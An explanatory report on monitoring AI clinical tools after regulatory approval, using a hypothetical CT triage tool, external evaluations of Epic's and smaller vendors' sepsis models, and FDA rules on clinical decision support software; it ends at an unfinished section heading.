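# Monitoring AI clinical tools from small vendors after approval

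## What is monitored, by whom, and what can go wrong after approval

AI clinical tools use trained models to inform or carry out diagnosis, prediction, treatment or documentation. Some mark suspicious areas on scans, some estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse, and some write up the consultation while the doctor talks. Regulators treat many of them as medical devices, so a company needs official permission before selling one. That permission rests on evidence from before the sale. Post-market surveillance, the collection and review of information about a device after it is on sale, has to deal with what happens later, including changes in the patients, scanners and staff habits around the model.

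Large manufacturers have departments that monitor their products after approval. Many AI clinical tools come from companies with one or two products and a handful of customers, and these companies have to do the same job with far less information.

### A triage tool in three hospitals

A hypothetical company of twenty people sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and moves scans with likely bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. Three hospitals use it. Products like this are common. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes stroke and brain-bleed triage tools from firms such as Methinks Software, Brainomix and JLK under the same product code as one from Siemens.

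A patient comes to the emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. A doctor orders a CT scan in the electronic health record, and the order sends the patient's age, sex and reason for the scan to the scanner. The scanner sends its images to the hospital's image archive. A routing rule in the archive, often a few lines of configuration that the hospital's IT department wrote years ago, identifies head scans by their labels and forwards copies to the company's software. The model computes a score between 0 and 1, and if the score is above a fixed threshold, the software puts a flag beside the patient's name in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist opens the flagged scan first and writes a report into the health record. The emergency doctor reads the report and decides whether to call a neurosurgeon.

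The model is one link in that chain, and no single party can see all of it. The vendor knows the training data, the threshold and which version each hospital is running. Depending on its contracts, it may see the scans and scores, or only a log of the number of scans received and flags sent. It usually does not see the radiologist's report, and it almost never learns what happened to the patient. The hospital has the reports, the outcomes and its own staff's complaints, but it cannot look inside the model or easily find out whether the other two hospitals are having the same problems.

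The company that supplies the health record software controls the fields and connections through which the data travel. It knows in advance when an update will rename a field, but has little reason to know that a triage tool depends on the old name. Some vendors build their products on a large general-purpose model owned by another company, called a foundation-model supplier. That supplier sees at most the requests the vendor's software sends, and the vendor may get little notice when the model changes. The regulator has no live feed of scans or scores. It has the application file and any later reports from others, whose legal duties to report differ between the United States and Europe.

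### Drift, silent failure and misuse

In the spring, hospital A replaces its CT scanner. The new machine produces smoother images, in which small bleeds look fainter than they did in the training images, and the scores of patients with real bleeds fall even though the model has not changed. This is an example of drift, which is a change over time in a tool's inputs, in the link between inputs and outcomes, or in its accuracy. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked companies and hospitals how they measure AI devices in everyday use, lists many possible causes, including changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and hospital infrastructure. It also lists user behavior and new clinical guidelines, neither of which a vendor would find in its own logs.

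At hospital B, a technician tidies up the scan names and changes "CT HEAD" to "CT BRAIN". The routing rule finds no match, so it forwards nothing to the company's software. No error message appears because the software has received nothing to process. The radiologists see a worklist without flags, as they would on a quiet night. This is a silent failure, a fault that produces no warning and resembles normal operation.

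Hospital C's tool works and its scores are accurate. Its emergency doctors have noticed that flagged scans usually do show a bleed. At three in the morning, with a two-hour wait for the radiologist's report, some of them have begun to treat an unflagged scan as clean and send the patient home. The company tested the software only for ordering the radiologist's queue. In that role, a missed bleed is diagnosed later, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan. When doctors use the software to rule out a bleed, a patient whose bleed it missed has already gone home by the time the radiologist reads the scan. This is misuse, meaning use for patients, tasks or decisions outside the tool's stated purpose. Misuse can be unintentional, as it probably is at hospital C.

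Which of these problems a company detects depends on what it monitors. Comparing scores from month to month can reveal the new scanner at hospital A. A simpler check, comparing the number of head scans taken with the number received, would expose the broken routing rule at hospital B within a day, provided someone at the hospital supplies the number taken. Hospital C's problem does not show up in the tool's data. A company that monitors only the model's accuracy on the scans it receives may catch the problem at A but will miss those at B and C.

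### Accuracy on 1,000 patients

Monitoring also requires a metric, and the usual candidates behave quite differently. Suppose 1,000 patients have head scans at one hospital and 100 of them have a bleed. The radiologist's final report is the ground truth, meaning the verified diagnosis against which the tool's output is judged.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 |
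| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. The radiologists care most about positive predictive value and the alert burden, which here is 135 interruptions per 1,000 scans.

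Suppose a hospital that scans more freely uses the same tool, and only 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned there have a bleed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool flags 18 of the 20 bleeds and 49 of the 980 patients without one. Its positive predictive value drops from 67% to 27%. Nearly three out of four alerts are now false, so staff may well stop looking at them. Sensitivity is also harder to measure, because with only 20 bleeds, one more miss lowers the measured value by five percentage points.

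AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The first hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the patient with the bleed has the higher score in 85,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

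A model is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Of the 135 flagged patients in the table, two in three had a bleed, so a well-calibrated model would give that group an average score of about 0.67. If the average is 0.95, the model overestimates the risk, and a doctor who relies on the score will overestimate it too.

AUROC is popular because it sums up a model in one figure, but it can miss failures that matter for monitoring. Suppose the new scanner at hospital A halves every patient's score. AUROC stays at 0.95 because the order of the patients is the same, but many of the real bleeds now fall below the unchanged threshold and are no longer flagged. A monthly report with only AUROC would make the tool look healthy. Calibration and sensitivity would both reveal the problem, but they require outcomes, which the hospital holds.

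### What authorization settles

In the United States, a device can reach the market by three main routes. Clearance, also called 510(k), is for moderate-risk devices and requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the product is safe and effective. People often call all of these devices "FDA-approved," which overstates the review most of them received.

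In the European Union, a maker puts a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets the legal requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body must first check the maker's evidence.

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230. None of the devices uses generative AI, and in August FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to assess and monitor products that do.

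The total is a rough guide to how many AI clinical tools are in use. It can overcount because a new version of an old product can get its own entry. It also misses some devices, because FDA finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. More importantly, it omits a good deal of clinical software that is not legally a device. The Congressional Research Service explained in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that US law excludes software for administrative support and for keeping patient records, along with some decision-support software whose reasoning a professional can review independently. A tool that only drafts notes will often be excluded too, so it has no FDA authorization and no post-authorization stage.

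An authorized tool's file contains little evidence of how well the tool will work two years later, and lax standards are only part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service points out that FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same in use. But even a model that never changes can perform differently over time, as hospital A's scanner shows. FDA says in its request for comment that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". A test on stored scans also could not have captured the habit that emergency doctors at hospital C formed later.

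Better trials before sale would help answer a different question, whether the tool benefits patients at all. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the search would miss studies that companies never registered or published. They would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that, for most of these tools, use in hospitals is the first chance to find out whether they help patients.

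### Which vendors are small

The law sets its size thresholds by revenue and headcount. According to FDA's *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees*, a company pays lower application fees if its gross receipts or sales, including those of its affiliates, were $100 million or less in the most recent tax year. At $30 million or less, FDA also waives the fee for a first premarket approval application, but not for 510(k) applications, the route that 96% of the listed AI devices took. At $1 million or less, a company can avoid the annual registration fee if it proves financial hardship, but FDA currently accepts only active bankruptcy as proof.

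The European Commission's *SME definition* limits small and medium-sized enterprises to those with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Within that group, a "small" enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a "micro" enterprise fewer than 10.

These legal limits are too high to be useful for monitoring. A firm with $90 million in sales can afford a statistician and a safety team, and it probably has enough customers to notice when one hospital's figures look odd. A twenty-person company with three hospital customers has neither advantage. It is more useful to define a "small vendor" as a company with few products, staff and customer sites, which will normally fall well inside the legal limits.

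It is hard to say how many of the makers fit that description. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, classed 474 of the 576 manufacturers they found on FDA's list as start-ups. These held 928 of the 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, while 70 large incumbents held 385. They defined start-ups as companies founded in 2010 or later and not yet mature, so some have hundreds of employees. They classified makers with few devices by founding year and naming conventions. Another analysis of the same 1,430 authorizations, which AuntMinnie reported in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found 740 companies, presumably because it merged fewer variant names and subsidiaries. It found that 502 companies had a single authorized device, while 13 held 247 between them. The 502 would include any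 large firm with only one AI product. Still, both analyses suggest that many makers have very few devices on the market.

The detailed evidence about what happens after deployment comes mostly from large vendors' products, especially tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that reach many hospitals through large suppliers of health record software. A tool used in hundreds of hospitals will eventually run in one that has researchers on staff and outcomes they can analyze, but a tool used in three community hospitals may never do so. The same false-alert calculations apply to a twenty-person company's product, but an outside team is much less likely to do them.

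## Sepsis prediction tools and what checks after deployment found

Doctors often recognize sepsis late, although many of the clues, such as temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, are already in the patient's electronic record. In 2018, Epic Systems, one of the largest sellers of record software to US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which reads these data and warns staff. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The first version was essentially a weighted sum of items in the record, with the same weights at every hospital.

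Hundreds of hospitals began using Epic's sepsis prediction tool before anyone outside the company had checked it thoroughly. The later checks are probably the fullest public record of how an AI clinical tool performs in use.

### The first model at Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

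The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct and 6,128 were false, a positive predictive value of 12%. A hospital that flagged the same number of patients at random would catch about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught nearly twice as many as chance would.

In 660 of the 843 sepsis cases that the tool flagged, the patient received antibiotics on time. An alert could have changed care only in the other 183, which is one in every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

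Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUROC of 0.63 when checked after deployment, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Epic disputed the study in a statement to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before going live. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

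Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak. Epic suggested a score between five and eight, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen six for the hospital's real alerts (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more. The threshold does not affect the AUROC. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether they justify alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations depends on how long an alert takes to deal with and what the nurse would otherwise be doing, and the study did not measure either.

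### What counts as sepsis

No single test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so each study has to choose how to define a case. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), along with diagnosis codes, which counted only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ damage.

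Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He objected that billing varies between hospitals, and that a model based on it predicts the sepsis doctors have recognized, at the time they recognize it, whereas hospitals want warnings about cases doctors have not recognized.

Kamran and colleagues computed the first model's AUROC three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. It was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, with only the scores from before staff ordered a first test or treatment for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had already begun treatment.

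The 0.47 figure comes from a severe test, because any model has less information to work with early in a hospital stay. It also comes from a single hospital. But an alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and at that stage the score gave Michigan's staff no information.

The choice of sepsis definition changes a model's measured performance even when the timing stays the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians, and evaluated it against three standard definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 2,366 encounters involved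 sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under a CDC definition for public health surveillance, 3,881 did and the AUROC was 0.85.

A vendor that can pick its definition of sepsis after seeing the results can raise its tool's reported AUROC by up to 0.09 without changing the tool. Similarly, if a hospital changes how it labels sepsis between annual checks, the tool will seem to have improved or deteriorated even if it hasn't.

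### The COVID-19 shutdown

In April 2020, before the Michigan results came out in 2021, the hospital's committee for clinical AI turned off the model's alerts because so many were spurious. Wards were filling with COVID-19 patients, who had fevers without bacterial sepsis, so the link between fever and sepsis that the model relied on no longer held. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) used the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* as their example of "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. One of them chaired the committee, and another, Suchi Saria, founded Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis tool.

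Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how sepsis alerts changed across four health systems at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had a combined 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients set one off. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634 and the number of alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363, so 21% of patients set one off.

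Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts do not show that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker, so a good model would also have flagged a larger share of them. The rise in total alerts is a problem either way, because even correct alerts take up time and hospitals had built their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

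Michigan learned that alerts had increased when nurses complained, and it paused them between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. It could have seen the increase sooner in the data. Across the 24 hospitals, the weekly share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%, then 15%, then 21%.

A company with three customers can draw the same chart if its logs include the number of patients scored, but interpreting it is harder. Alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied much more at the smaller ones, so a small vendor might have seen one customer's alerts double while another's stayed flat. It could reasonably have suspected a technical fault at the first hospital, and would have needed someone on the wards to explain the increase.

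### One model, many hospitals

Accuracy also varies between hospitals in ordinary times. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared the Epic sepsis model's accuracy at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is probably harder to pick out among patients who are already very ill. A company's product may therefore do better in community hospitals than in teaching hospitals, so test results from one kind may not hold in the other.

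A 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools. The average AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that the current one adapts to each hospital.

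Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each one went live. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared its other results at that setting.

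| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

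Epic's first model, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than version 2 at every site. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first model.

The row of scores matters most to a vendor with several customers. A single threshold of 35 would suit MetroHealth, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases and would catch fewer at 35, possibly far fewer. Lowering the threshold to 14 for every hospital would give Emory's staff many more false alerts. The vendor therefore needs a separate threshold for each hospital, and it cannot set one without a list of that hospital's confirmed sepsis cases.

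Some of the spread may come from the retraining. All four systems fitted the model to their own records before going live, so scores of 14 at Michigan and Emory come from slightly different models. Wong and colleagues could not say how version 2 performs without retraining.

The last row of the table affects how to read the others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, which is 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed. At Emory the same calculation gives 54%. Excluding these patients is defensible in a test of the model, since doctors may well have recognized many of them on arrival, but a hospital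 that expects the tool to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will overestimate it.

The definition of sepsis also misses some cases. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whom both the software and the doctors overlooked appears in the data as not having sepsis.

Many hospitals also have too little data to retrain a tool. Dutta and colleagues fitted version 2 to Mass General Brigham using about 250,000 encounters, which were five months of records from a large system. The system's two critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, had 11,215 encounters between them during the study. Of those, 102 involved sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 19 under the quality-reporting definition. If a tool caught 60% of cases, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way with 102 cases and about 22 with 19. A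 company whose customers are all similar to these two hospitals cannot measure sensitivity precisely at each site in half a year.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

So far, the figures for version 2 mostly treat each hospital stay as one prediction. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to respond to each alert as it comes.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's sepsis model per patient and per prediction on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The model ran silently, with the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. There were six false alerts for every true one in the per-patient evaluation and 24 in the per-prediction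 evaluation.

The gap comes from how the per-patient method chooses its scores. For a patient who develops sepsis on the third day, the method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms on the first two days. For a patient who never develops sepsis, it uses the highest score from the entire stay, but half of those stays at Tufts lasted less than five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. Both choices make the model look better. They also rely on knowing which eight hours will matter, which ward staff cannot know in advance.

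For each hour of the stay, the per-prediction method takes the highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis follows in the next eight. This is closer to the nurse's situation, though the result depends on the time windows chosen.

The 0.62 is low compared with other per-prediction results. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window at their four systems, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Those hospitals had retrained the model, whereas Tufts ran it as shipped. The method may also explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged, so their figure probably doesn't reflect the model's ability to rank new arrivals as higher risk than patients on their fourth day. Still, a hospital without a data team would run the model as shipped, and many small vendors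 sell to such hospitals.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. A vendor usually does not control this setting and may not know that a customer has changed it, even though the change can remove most of the model's predictive ability.

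### Prenosis and AlgoDx

Small companies sell sepsis tools too, but there is much less public evidence about them. Prenosis, a Chicago company, got the first FDA authorization for an AI sepsis tool in April 2024, through the De Novo route. MedTech Dive noted at the time that hospitals were already using sepsis software that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic's first model had been in use for about six years by then.

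According to the FDA (2024) order, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs from a patient's record to place the patient in one of four risk groups. It makes one prediction per patient and does not monitor them afterward. It is only for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis and for whom the doctor has ordered a blood culture. This restriction limits the harm the tool can do, since a doctor is already paying attention, and makes it easier to check, because every patient it scores has a blood culture on file. The order also set the legal class for later sepsis software and requires the maker to keep measuring performance in real use.

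Buyers can easily misread an authorization, and NAVOY is an example. This machine-learning product from the Stockholm company AlgoDx predicts sepsis in intensive care and has been sold in Europe since its CE mark in 2021. AlgoDx (2023) announced that FDA had accepted its De Novo application for review, and described the trial behind the product as the largest randomized trial ever run with a sepsis algorithm.

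In July 2024 FDA cleared an AlgoDx product called NAVOYCDS, which is much simpler than the European machine-learning model. According to the summary from FDA (2024), the product calculates the qSOFA score and is not for diagnosis or treatment decisions. A nurse can work out the score by hand, giving one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. FDA required no clinical performance testing. The trade site Medical Device Developments nevertheless reported that the cleared product combined 20 parameters, including blood gases and laboratory values, a description that matches the European model.

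A hospital that relied on the news report would think it was buying a model that had been tested in a randomized trial. The two products also need different monitoring. A sum of three vital signs can go wrong if a data feed breaks, but it has no trained weights that can go out of date.

### Bayesian Health's continuous monitor

Bayesian Health, a New York start-up that grew out of Johns Hopkins University, makes the tool closest to Epic's. Its Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors every adult in the hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA cleared it on April 30, 2026, as substantially equivalent to the Prenosis tool.

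The FDA (2026) summary lists 115 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications, procedures and the patient's complaint on arrival. The software shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the health record within an hour of new data. A record update or a change in hospital practice can disrupt any of these inputs, and there are about five times as many as Prenosis has to maintain.

The company tested the software on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer program first set aside the encounters with no sign of infection and organ damage, and physicians reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began. They found 233 cases. The software flagged 185 of these (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset, and did not flag 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis (89.5%).

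The company had set a target in advance: for both figures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 80%. The figure for encounters without sepsis passed easily, but the interval for sepsis cases ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, so the software missed its target. FDA cleared the software anyway, citing its overall performance.

The study produced 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct, a positive predictive value of 11.7%. FDA attributed the low figure to the fact that only about 3% of the patients had sepsis, because the tool monitors all patients, while Prenosis scores only those suspected of having sepsis. This explanation is sound, as the two CT-scan hospitals in the previous section show, but it means that FDA judged the two products equivalent although they are used on very different patients.

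The timing rule deserves more attention than the missed target. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so one that appeared 20 hours after sepsis began was a success. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reported that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but the clearance study did not test that. Kamran and colleagues had shown how excluding late predictions can affect the results for Epic's first model, and nobody has published the same test for the cleared version of TREWS.

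The summary has other gaps that matter to a hospital about to buy. It pools results from the four hospitals, so a buyer cannot see whether accuracy varied between them as much as it did for Epic. The company did not validate the software on children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or trauma patients whom doctors had not yet stabilized. The summary reports no significant differences by race, sex, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 sepsis cases, the study could easily have missed a fairly large difference in a small group. The summary describes the plan for monitoring the device on the market in general terms and does not specify how large a drop in accuracy would oblige the company to act.

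The evidence for Bayesian Health's tool, TREWS, also includes a published study by Adams and colleagues at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for other differences. This was a relative reduction of 18.7% (confidence interval 9.4% to 27%).

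Another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, calls this rare prospective evidence that such an alert can improve outcomes, but the study's comparison does not support that much. All the patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, and the study compared alerts that staff acted on quickly with alerts that they did not. It did not randomize the response. Staff probably confirm an alert fastest when the case is obvious and the ward is quiet, and patients may do better in those conditions with or without software. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The study is good evidence that patients whom staff treat promptly after an alert survive more often, but much weaker evidence that the alert caused the prompt treatment.

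Sepsis alerts can be tested in randomized comparisons. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at a single hospital in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. In the alert group, 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% with usual care. But only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any effect on care or patients.

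### Who checks a tool in five hospitals

Outsiders could study Epic's models because so many hospitals run them. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. Tuttle and colleagues knew of three earlier outside evaluations of that version, so with theirs there was about one for every 180 hospitals. At that rate, a tool used in five hospitals would have roughly a 3% chance of a single published evaluation. This estimate is crude because one study can cover several hospitals, and a start-up's first customers are more likely than average to be research centers. Evaluation was slow even for Epic, whose version 2 came out in November 2022, while the four-system study appeared in February 2026.

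The first customers also tend to have ties to the company. Bayesian Health's software was already running in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals seven months before the FDA cleared it (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). Cleveland Clinic has the patients and researchers for a proper evaluation, but Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reported that it has also invested in the company. Its evaluation could still be honest, but a hospital considering the software would want a second opinion from someone who hasn't invested in the company.

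An outsider with no installed copy of a model can try to rebuild it from its published description. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, took a similar approach at a hospital in Utrecht with the TREWScore, which predicts septic shock. They ran into trouble over which patients the score applied to, which inputs their own records contained and how to define the outcome. They also observed that few early warning scores are ever tested outside the hospital that developed them. Outsiders can't rebuild a commercial product this way if its model is secret.

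That leaves hospitals to check the tools themselves. Epic's scores are stored in the hospital's own database, so Dutta and colleagues could extract them alongside the diagnoses. A hospital that buys a cloud service from a start-up should make sure that its own records keep every score, including those too low to raise a flag. Without them, nobody can later work out what a different threshold would have caught. Hospitals can also combine results without sharing patient data, as in the four-system study, where each site analyzed its own data by a common method and shared only the results. Five community hospitals could do the same for a small vendor's tool if one of them had someone who could write the analysis.

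## What United States law requires after a tool is on the market

A maker's duties after its software is on the market depend on whether the software is legally a device and on the rules FDA has attached to that type of device. The makers of three tools used in the same hospital can therefore have very different duties. The maker of an authorized sepsis alert must have a plan for measuring the alert's accuracy in use. The maker of a brain-bleed triage tool must handle complaints and report serious harm, but no general rule requires it to measure accuracy. The maker of a program that estimates patients' long-term heart risk may have no monitoring duty that FDA will enforce.

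### Decision support outside device law

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a device. Clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals make decisions about a patient's care, falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
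- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that detects bleeding on CT scans is a device because it analyzes images. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because its user is not a health professional. A program that warns a doctor about interactions between two drugs can meet all four conditions and so not be a device.

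The hardest cases concern what counts as a recommendation. FDA accepts a list of options, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, which made most risk calculators devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that replaced it in January, no longer contains that statement. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements. The guidance pairs examples on either side of the line:

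| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
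| Drafts a summary and diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the scan itself |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA chose not to regulate the products on the left but did not declare them non-devices. The agency can reverse that choice. The two lawyers, who advise companies on FDA rules, also found it unusual that FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

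Most entries in the right-hand column are there because the decision is urgent. People tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and FDA argues that the tendency grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to weigh other information. A doctor can check the reasoning behind a one-year risk estimate before the next appointment, but a nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night can't. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), therefore lists an alert for sepsis or stroke as a device even when it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record.

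FDA took the same position on sepsis alerts in 2022, but Epic's tool stayed in use without authorization. A product can legally be a device without FDA having reviewed it.

A company whose software makes a seven-day prediction can't easily tell whether FDA will review it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA has not said how far ahead a prediction must look to escape review. FDA's examples don't settle the question either. The agency still regulates software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings, but it gives no time horizon for that example. A large firm can ask its regulatory lawyers and absorb the cost of a wrong answer, but for a start-up the answer may decide whether it can afford to launch.

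### What remains for an excluded tool

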